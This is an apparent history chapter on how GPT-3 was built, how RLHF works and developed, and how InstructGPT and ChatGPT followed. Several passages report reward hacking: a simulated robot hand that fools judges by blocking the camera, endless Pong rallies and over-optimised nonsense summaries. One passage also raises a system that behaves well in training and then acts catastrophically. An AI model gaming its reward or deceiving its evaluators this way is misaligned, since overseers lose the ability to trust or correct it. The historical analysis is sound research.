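The reasoning was roughly that somebody was going to build very large language models, and if OpenAI held back, a less careful developer would get there first and probably deploy the model straight away. By getting there well before anyone else, OpenAI could use its lead to make its model safe before releasing it. The plan's value therefore depended on how long the lead was. A model slightly larger than GPT-2 would have gained very little time, so OpenAI needed to make a jump that others couldn't quickly match.

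Microsoft was about to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, then the most powerful available for this work, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. By Hao's account, a few dozen chips still counted as a large run. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and a V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations of the relevant kind per second. At a quarter of that speed, the training would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips and more than six years on 50.

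It is unclear whether GPT-3's training run used all 10,000 GPUs. Hao's figure is the number Amodei wanted, and Brown and colleagues wrote only that they trained on V100s in part of a cluster provided by Microsoft, without saying how many.

Many colleagues doubted that the idea would work, and some thought smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. But Sutskever's belief in scale, Brockman's wish for publicity and Altman's ambition all helped Amodei. None of those reasons required holding the model back afterwards, so the coalition had much less reason to agree on that than on scaling up.

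The safety researchers who pressed for the largest possible run may also have been frightened of it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the technology publication The Information, Amodei's team worried before training began that GPT-3 might reach the level of AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's investment for months. Amodei also pushed for reviews of whether research was too dangerous to share, and made much of his team's code and many of its internal chat channels private, while OpenAI was still encouraging its staff to publish. This account is second-hand, but it fits the plan that Hao describes.

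### What GPT-3 could do

A model of this size needed far more text than the Reddit-linked pages provided. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They trained a simple classifier to recognise pages resembling their better sources, used it to discard most of the archive, and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. They then added two collections of books, English Wikipedia and a larger set of Reddit-linked pages. The filtered archive supplied 60% of the training text. They sampled the better sources more often relative to their size, so the model was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

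The GPT-3 team had also meant to remove from the training data every passage that appeared in the tests they planned to use. A bug left some of them in, and when the team found out, training the model again would have cost too much. They instead checked how much the overlap had inflated each score, and mostly found little effect.

The main finding was that GPT-3 could perform new tasks through few-shot learning. The user puts between 10 and 100 examples in the prompt, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Earlier systems needed fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

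| Test | What it involves | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language-understanding tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions from web searches | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| Word in Context | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

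These results are mixed. Guessing on Word in Context would score 50%, and GPT-3 did little better than chance on several other tests that involve comparing two sentences. It sometimes contradicted itself or became incoherent in long passages. But unlike GPT-3, most of the systems in the last column had been trained specifically for the task. Human judges also had difficulty telling GPT-3's short news articles from real ones.

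The trend across model sizes was probably more important than any single score. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and larger models benefited more from examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%. Readers could see that a capability nearly absent in small models became useful in large ones and had not obviously stopped improving.

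Few-shot learning also made GPT-3 much easier to sell, because OpenAI didn't have to collect a dataset for each customer. Customers could write a few examples themselves and have a rough version of what they wanted within minutes.

### Who built it

The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors and ends with an unusually detailed statement of what each did. According to the statement's last line, Amodei "designed and led the research". Kaplan and McCandlish first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and used their scaling laws to guide the choice of model size and data. Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and Amodei ran the pretraining experiments. The acknowledgements thank Irving and Christiano for early discussions of scaling language models.

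Six of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors are usually counted among Anthropic's founders: Dario Amodei, Brown, Mann, Kaplan, McCandlish and Clark. Three of them were among the four who ran the pretraining. Clark led the analysis of the model's social effects, so the six should not all count as people who made GPT-3 more capable. Daniela Amodei, another founder, was not an author, but she helped announce GPT-2 and managed some of OpenAI's technical teams.

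The other 25 did much of the work. Radford had been the first to show few-shot learning in a language model, and he gathered and filtered the data with Mann. The statement describes Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling this kind of model. Rewon Child and Scott Gray contributed a way for the network to relate distant words with less computation, and six engineers adapted OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models. Still, the safety group supplied the leader, the forecast and most of the people central to the training run. Colleagues with no stake in Anthropic signed the same statement, so it is better evidence than anything the founders have said since.

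"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, treats danger much as the GPT-2 announcement did. Its section on broader impacts covers deliberate misuse, bias and energy use. Brown and colleagues had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and malware, and found talk about GPT-2 but no successful use of it. They did not discuss losing control of a more advanced system, or explain that their leader hoped to use the model to gain time for safety work.

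### How rivals learned from it

The GPT-3 paper did the most to spread the idea of scaling. It gave the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for all eight models, and the mixture of training data. Rivals still needed chips and engineers, but they now had evidence that the money would not be wasted. In a discussion summarized in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), researchers found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

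On 11 June 2020, within weeks of the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI (2020) released an interface that let selected customers send text to its GPT-3 models and receive a continuation. Early users included Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet. On 22 September OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. By then it had received tens of thousands of applications to use the interface, which suggested that people would pay for it.

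Hao reports that Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI. The memo set out the case for scaling large language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", roughly the idea that training on language alone could lead to very general intelligence. The GPT-3 paper appeared more than seven months later, and by Hao's account DeepMind moved more resources to the work only after that. The memo may have helped, but GPT-3's results did more to persuade DeepMind. No policy on releasing models could have prevented a safety researcher from taking the argument for scale to a competitor in this way.

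Hao writes that researchers at other companies were excited but executives were reluctant. People at Google were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the transformer, which Google had invented. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but the company's leaders did not take up the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta, then still called Facebook, asked for similar resources but had to scrape together their own. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought pure scaling would soon reach its limits. In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu became interested but treated large models as one more research project.

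Hao concludes that GPT-3 was "massively accelerating" the trend toward larger models, but also that the industry committed itself fully only after ChatGPT. These claims are compatible if the first is about research teams and the second about company strategy. Research teams at AI21 Labs, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia responded by building models at GPT-3's scale or above. Hao may slightly understate how much Google changed before ChatGPT, though. Google published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, so a team there had already obtained a great deal of computing power.

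### What happened to the head start

Amodei's plan assumed that the people who built the model could decide when everyone else would benefit from it. GPT-3 did give them a lead. It was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type, and the previous largest, with 17 billion parameters, was only months old. But they had much less control over what happened once they had that lead.

Part of the trouble was the cost, since the largest possible model would also be the most expensive. When OpenAI explained why it was selling access to GPT-3, the first reason it gave was that the income would help fund its research, safety and policy work. It also said that few organisations could run such large models themselves, and that a company can cut off a customer who misuses a model but can't recall a model it has given away. These reasons are all reasonable, but they supported releasing GPT-3 soon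 in a controlled way, and the original plan had been to wait.

Knowledge about GPT-3 spread even faster than the product. OpenAI never published the model's parameters, but the paper revealed that such a model was worth building, which was more useful to a rival than the model itself. Publishing was the step the researchers controlled most directly. They could have delayed the paper or left out the training details. Instead, they scaled up as planned and then described the work in full, after the experience with GPT-2 had already shown how soon others could follow a published recipe.

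The lead also belonged to OpenAI rather than to its safety researchers, so a plan to gain time for safety depended on people who cared about safety still being in charge when the time came to use it. Amodei and much of his group left to found Anthropic about half a year after OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API, and whatever remained of the lead stayed with Altman and Brockman.

Defenders can make a decent case for the way OpenAI released the model. OpenAI (2024) points out that because it kept its later models on its own servers, it could work with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using them. The hackers could have run an openly released model on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. In a review of its first two years of selling access, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and it thinks it could not have learned this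 from research alone. It also found that basic safety research made the models more useful commercially, which critics could cite as readily as defenders.

A bolder defence is that the head start worked better than it looks. If Hao is right that rival companies did not fully commit until after ChatGPT, OpenAI had about two and a half years in which few others were trying as hard. Researchers used some of that time to develop human feedback on large models. But the plan was justified only if somebody less careful was close behind, so the slower the rivals were, the weaker that justification is. Nvidia's 2019 model and the 17-billion-parameter model after it show that others were already scaling up, but not that anyone else was about to attempt a model ten times larger.

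Amodei still wants safety work to have time to catch up, but he now argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must provide that time by slowing the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities.

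## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works and why it was built

OpenAI's safety team wanted stronger language models mainly so that it could train them on people's judgements. It already had a method, RLHF, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues had used to train simulated robots and game-playing programs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Irving and their colleagues then adapted it to language, and by 2020 they had a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones.

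### From comparisons to a trained model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for each thing it tries and adjusts itself to earn more. This works well when the reward is the score in a game, but much less well when someone has to invent a formula for it. To score summaries, researchers had long used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without human feedback. On summaries from their feedback-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

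RLHF replaces the formula with a prediction of what people would choose:

1. The model in training, called the policy, produces two or more outputs for the same prompt.
2. A person picks the best one.
3. After many such choices, a reward model learns to give each output a score that predicts which one people will pick.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its outputs get higher scores.

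The researchers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and repeat the process.

The reward model saves much human labour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the first large language experiment, in which the policy was trained on 2 million outputs while people made at most 60,000 choices. The researchers had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model changed. The researchers switched to comparisons, which people could make more consistently.

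To turn choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. The loss works as it does in pretraining, but with the person's actual choice in place of the next piece of text:

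loss = −ln P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the training program changes the reward model's parameters so that B's score rises and A's falls. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the reward model gave the rejected summary, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

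People also make careless mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random. This kept one odd choice from having too much influence on the reward model.

A reward model is reliable only for outputs fairly similar to the ones that people have compared. If the policy is free to chase the score, it will find strange outputs that the reward model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues show what happened when they trained a model to write cheerful text with nothing to hold it back. It produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model, an idea they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

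R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives output y in response to prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The value of β determines how strongly the policy favors summary A over summary B. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write either. The best possible policy under this penalty weights the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), so A becomes more likely than B by a factor of e^(0.8/β). With β at 0.4, the factor is about 7, and the policy still writes B fairly often. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the factor is about 3,000, and the policy almost never writes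 B. In their experiments, training usually stopped some way short of this optimum.

### Earlier research on learning from preferences

Amodei's claim to have co-invented RLHF is reasonable if the term refers to the version that works with large neural networks, but the basic idea is older. Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already considered learning a reward function from human feedback and optimising it. They cited a long line of research on training programs from people's ratings and rankings, some of it from 2009. They also said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014.

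Those earlier systems handled much simpler problems. Akrour's had up to four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and the researchers had hand-coded the features that determined the reward. The 2017 method used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and it worked on simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and on video games with no hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues named scale as their key contribution, and the 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* also describes the work as extending preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning.

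OpenAI's safety team shares the credit with researchers elsewhere. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had six authors, three of whom (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg) worked at DeepMind. In 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues independently trained a summariser on human ratings at the same time as OpenAI, though with less data and smaller models.

### Backflips and Atari games

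The 2017 experiments tested whether people could teach a program a task without giving it access to the true reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better clip in each pair. Each choice typically took three to five seconds. The researchers trained several reward models at once and mostly asked about pairs on which the models disagreed, although choosing pairs this way sometimes made the results worse.

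On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The program learned substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the standard algorithm. That algorithm rarely passed another car by chance and so had little to learn from, whereas people gave the program credit for getting closer.

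The best-known result was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers had no reward function for the move, so they judged clips of the robot themselves. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the move. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

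The low cost was probably more important than any of the behaviours the programs learned. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did, or about 0.1% according to the abstract of Christiano and colleagues' conference version. For an Atari game, the computing cost about $25, and five hours of human labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Human judgement now cost about as much as the computing, although it had seemed far too expensive for systems that need thousands of hours of experience. Asking for even fewer comparisons would not have saved much. Christiano and colleagues presented this as a step towards "practical applications of deep RL to complex real-world tasks".

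The experiments also produced reward hacking, in which a program scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that helped people judge depth. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a different failure in the game Pong. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the program learned to hit the ball back and forth forever, without trying to win the point. More feedback during training would help with the endless rallies but not with the robot hand, because the people giving the feedback were fooled.

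### The plan to go beyond human judgement

In 2021 Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he thought of this simple form of RLHF as "the most basic thing you can do". Its central assumption is that a person can tell which of two behaviours is better. Christiano said he would find that very hard if an AI wrote two drafts of an infrastructure bill. He also worried about a system that behaves well during training and then does something catastrophic too quickly for anyone to correct.

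Before he could interest others in such problems, Christiano had to show sceptical researchers that training on human judgements was practical. He first considered using computer-generated answers instead of human ones, but his manager, Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

The next step was to have AI help people judge. In 2018, members of OpenAI's safety team proposed two ways to do this, iterated amplification and debate.

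In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of the current AI, and combining the answers. The AI is then trained to produce the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person can take on slightly harder questions in the next round. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five small problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned them almost as quickly as when it was trained on correct answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place, and the researchers acknowledged that their experiments could not show whether people can split up real problems this way.

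In debate, the method Irving favoured, a person decides which of two AI systems gave the most true and useful information. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with a question about where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person may not have known about the passport problem or the expedited service, but can judge the argument once the systems have raised them.

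Debate depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues supported this assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited computing power can check answers to a certain class of problems alone, but with two perfect debaters, the judge can settle a much larger class. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when it saw random pixels and 88.9% when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. Neither result is much evidence about whether people can judge debates between systems that know far more than they do, and Irving and colleagues called for experiments to test this.

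Debate and amplification both use RLHF. People would not have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues planned to train a reward model on a sample of human verdicts and use it to judge most of the rest. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expected many uses of amplification to involve learning a reward function from the person and the AI assistants working together. Christiano and his colleagues published the larger plan before they had RLHF working on language models, which supports his later account of his motives.

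### The move to language models

Both amplification and debate require people and machines to discuss complicated questions, so Christiano wanted to try RLHF on language as soon as possible. In mid-2017 Radford helped him build a prototype with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a text-processing design that transformers soon replaced. The results did not look promising enough to justify a larger version. Christiano had hoped to finish a language project in the first half of 2018 and to have an early form of amplification running on language models around the end of that year. By his own estimate, both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

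Irving started a larger team in 2018 to fine-tune language models on human feedback. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure for training and running these models, because Radford and others were still developing GPT-2. Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Amodei worked on both projects, and the feedback team eventually fine-tuned GPT-2.

Ziegler and colleagues reported the results in September 2019. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and asked people to choose the best of four outputs, so people compared more outputs for each prompt they read. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to this case with four terms in the denominator.

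The easier tasks were to continue a book passage in a particular style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description. Using 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference. The model could already write cheerfully, so people only had to show it that they wanted this.

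Learning to summarise was much harder and took 60,000 comparisons. The model mostly learned to copy, and about 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries came straight from the source. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they preferred a simple program that just copied the first three sentences of the source to the model.

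Copying kept the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the copied news summaries contained only claims that the source supported. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. But the researchers thought that the human-written summaries were better than the copied ones. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggested that labellers wanted to work quickly and had found an easy rule, choosing whichever summary copied. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The reward model learned this rule from the labellers, and the policy then learned it from the reward model.

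A programming mistake produced a more alarming failure. It reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the model to produce the text people disliked most. The same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty twice, so the two reversals cancelled out and the penalty still kept the model's language natural. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

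Ziegler and colleagues expected human feedback to improve capabilities by correcting mistakes that imitation misses, especially in dialogue. They also argued that the research mattered for safety, calling it a step towards debate and amplification. Both arguments appear in their conclusion, so they recognized the commercial potential at the time, before critics pointed it out.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

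Irving left for DeepMind soon afterwards, and Christiano took over the group, by then called the Reflection team. For the next experiment, its members put much more effort into working with the people who judged the model's output. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how they hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, and answered their questions in a shared chat room and on video calls. The researchers also collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training, which gave them time to check the quality. The contractors now agreed with the researchers in 77% of choices between two summaries, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

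Stiennon and colleagues used GPT-3-type models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and then received feedback training based on about 65,000 comparisons. Human judges compared the results with the users' own summaries:

| Model | Training | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|---|
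| About 12 billion parameters | Imitation only | 43% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Imitation, then RLHF | 61% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | Imitation, then RLHF | 70% |

Some of the improvement came from length, because labellers preferred longer summaries and the models learned to use all the space they had. After a correction for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all its feedback had been on Reddit posts.

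The human-written summaries came from Reddit users, not professional editors, so beating them does not show that the models reached human level. OpenAI said they probably had not. The comparison with imitation has a bigger weakness, because the human feedback came from careful comparisons that took labellers thousands of hours, while the imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of excellent summaries to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that careful human feedback helped a lot, but not how much of the benefit required reinforcement learning.

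They also measured what happens when a policy is trained too heavily to maximise the reward model's score. As they weakened the KL penalty, the summaries at first improved. Then people liked them less even as the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Given a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, one over-trained model wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Better reward models can delay this problem. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. The best one still only approached the accuracy of a single human judge.

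Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they did the work partly because of long-term concerns about misaligned AI. Mistakes in a summary are easy to spot, but those of a more capable system might be subtle and dangerous. They next wanted to train models on tasks that people can't easily evaluate, using AI tools to help people judge the results. They also warned that others could use the same method to make models more persuasive or manipulative.

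The results also had obvious commercial value. A model trained with human feedback had beaten one about ten times its size, which would be much more expensive to run. The feedback training was itself expensive, taking about 320 GPU-days for the larger feedback-trained model, but OpenAI described it as more cost-effective than simply scaling up when the aim was a high-quality model for a specific task. The method could also work for translation, dialogue or any other task where people can compare outputs.

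Christiano thought the method now seemed ready for use in products. Some of his team worked on simple tasks in which people needed AI systems to handle part of the problem, as he had originally planned. Others started applying human feedback to OpenAI's commercial models. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

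## What human feedback added to ChatGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, which Lowe's group had developed, the default model for its paying customers. Ten months later a team under Schulman used almost the same method to make ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who heads a nonprofit that runs online forums on AI risk, argues that RLHF made ChatGPT commercially possible, but Christiano thinks a version without RLHF would have done nearly as well.

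### InstructGPT

GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gives the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might respond with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's Alignment team, led by Lowe and Leike, did this. The paper's 20 authors include Schulman and Christiano. The team used the same procedure as in the summarisation experiments, but applied it to any instruction a customer might give.

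OpenAI's team needed instructions to train on, but customers rarely gave GPT-3 any because it didn't follow them well. The team therefore asked its roughly 40 contractors to write the first ones. In January 2021 OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT on its commercial interface, and customers' requests to that version gave the team most of the prompts it needed next. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team used these for supervised fine-tuning. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' outputs. Ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the team could collect data for the reward model quickly.

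Contractors then compared the largest InstructGPT with other models of the same size, 175 billion parameters:

| Alternative to InstructGPT | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that included examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on FLAN, a set of academic language tasks | 78% |
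| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on T0, a similar set | 79% |

The 71% and 73% come from separate tests with overlapping margins of error. When the team measured all its models against the same baseline, a good prompt helped GPT-3, supervised fine-tuning helped more, and RLHF helped most.

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The small model contained much less knowledge, but it was more likely to attempt what the customer wanted. The test prompts came from people already using InstructGPT, which was unfair to GPT-3, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had produced it.

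The 73% is the best single measure of what RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning, and the gap is substantial. But only the RLHF model benefited from rankings on 33,000 prompts, so some of the gap may come from that extra human work, as with the summaries.

RLHF took little compute compared with pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 (about 0.1% as much) and the RLHF version took 60 (about 1.6%). Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at the time more cost-effective than training larger models. They meant this as good news for alignment, because companies are more likely to adopt a cheap method, but it was also a strong business case for RLHF.

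OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called this the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. It described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but customers found hard to bring out with prompts. On this account, nearly all of the capability came from pretraining, and human feedback made it accessible. That fits the small amount of compute used for the feedback training, though abilities are of very little use to customers who can't access them.

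The benefits for safety were uneven. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request. When asked for toxic text, it produced considerably more than GPT-3 did. It was also no less biased. The team had put helpfulness first during training and left refusing harmful requests for later. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

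### How Schulman's team made ChatGPT

Schulman had worked on WebGPT, a system that answered questions using a web browser. He told Patel in 2024 that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, so the next version obviously had to be conversational. His team started building it on GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that finished pretraining in early 2022.

The chatbot wasn't OpenAI's main project that year. GPT-4 finished pretraining in August, and the first versions tuned to follow instructions were unreliable but so good that people "forgot about chat for a little while". Schulman's team kept working on the chatbot and eventually combined the instruction data with its conversation data.

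Contractors wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of the training conversations, with suggestions from a model. Contractors then ranked alternative replies, and the team used the rankings for RLHF, repeating the process several times. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch announcement that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The credits begin with Schulman and his close collaborators, but also include Lowe, Leike and several others from the InstructGPT project.

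Conversation was a better task for raters than text completion. Schulman told Patel that "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" is a confusing instruction for both the model and the rater, whereas people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave. The resulting model had a more coherent personality and knew more about its own limitations. Raters also introduced habits that nobody had planned. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Leike said that the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" became common because raters ranked it highly.

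OpenAI tested the chatbot with friends and family. About a tenth of them used it every day, according to The Verge (2024), and two company founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. In mid-November, Schulman decided to launch by the end of the month. The team did not think it was taking a new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already available to developers. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT seemed a bit more factual and safer than existing models in limited tests, and that this was enough to go ahead.

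### An unexpected success

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". A report quoted by Willison (2023) says that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had been released. Some who knew bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January, with about 13 million visitors a day, and said they couldn't recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster.

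That December, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and moved staff onto competing products. They had known about large language models for years and had their own, but they were alarmed by evidence that the public wanted to talk to one and might do so instead of using a search engine.

The people who built ChatGPT found this hard to explain. Leike told Heaven that "honestly, we don't understand" what was driving it. He and Schulman both said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than models that developers had been able to use for almost a year. Leike thought it was better aligned, in the sense that it talked to people in dialogue and tried to be helpful. Liam Fedus, another member of the team, said the conversational data had made a big difference.

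### What Habryka and Christiano disagree about

Habryka and Christiano argued publicly in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, about how much RLHF had contributed to it. Habryka maintained that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. For two years before the launch, he had warned people working on RLHF that companies would need it to turn language models into products. He thought supervised training would have been a poor substitute, because good examples take a lot of work to produce and give developers less control over details. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because companies couldn't stop them from saying controversial things.

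Christiano replied that imitating good examples worked almost as well, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly to ordinary users and had made it easy for anyone to try. Those users then discovered how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or how good GPT-3 had already been. In his view, earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying models were far weaker.

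Habryka's claim that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is too strong, because ChatGPT also had a better base model, GPT-3.5, and new conversational data. Christiano's explanation fits the timing better, since models trained on the same base had been on sale for months without causing nearly as much excitement as ChatGPT. But Habryka may still be right that no company could have offered a chatbot to the general public without RLHF, even if RLHF was a small part of what people liked about it.

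Schulman's estimate falls between the two. Patel asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Schulman said someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made "something decently close", but would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs, not just one round of training on human-written answers. He described this process as a bit more like reinforcement learning.

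In its launch announcement, OpenAI mentioned a technical reason to train on the model's own outputs. The best answer to a question depends on what the model knows, which a contractor writing example answers can't see. Suppose a contractor writes an answer with the correct date of an obscure battle. If the model already knows the date, it learns to answer such questions. If it doesn't, it learns to give a confident date anyway. When people judge the model's own answers, they can penalise a wrong date and reward an admission of ignorance, but only if they know or check the facts. OpenAI acknowledged that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to rely on.

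### Two versions of GPT-3.5

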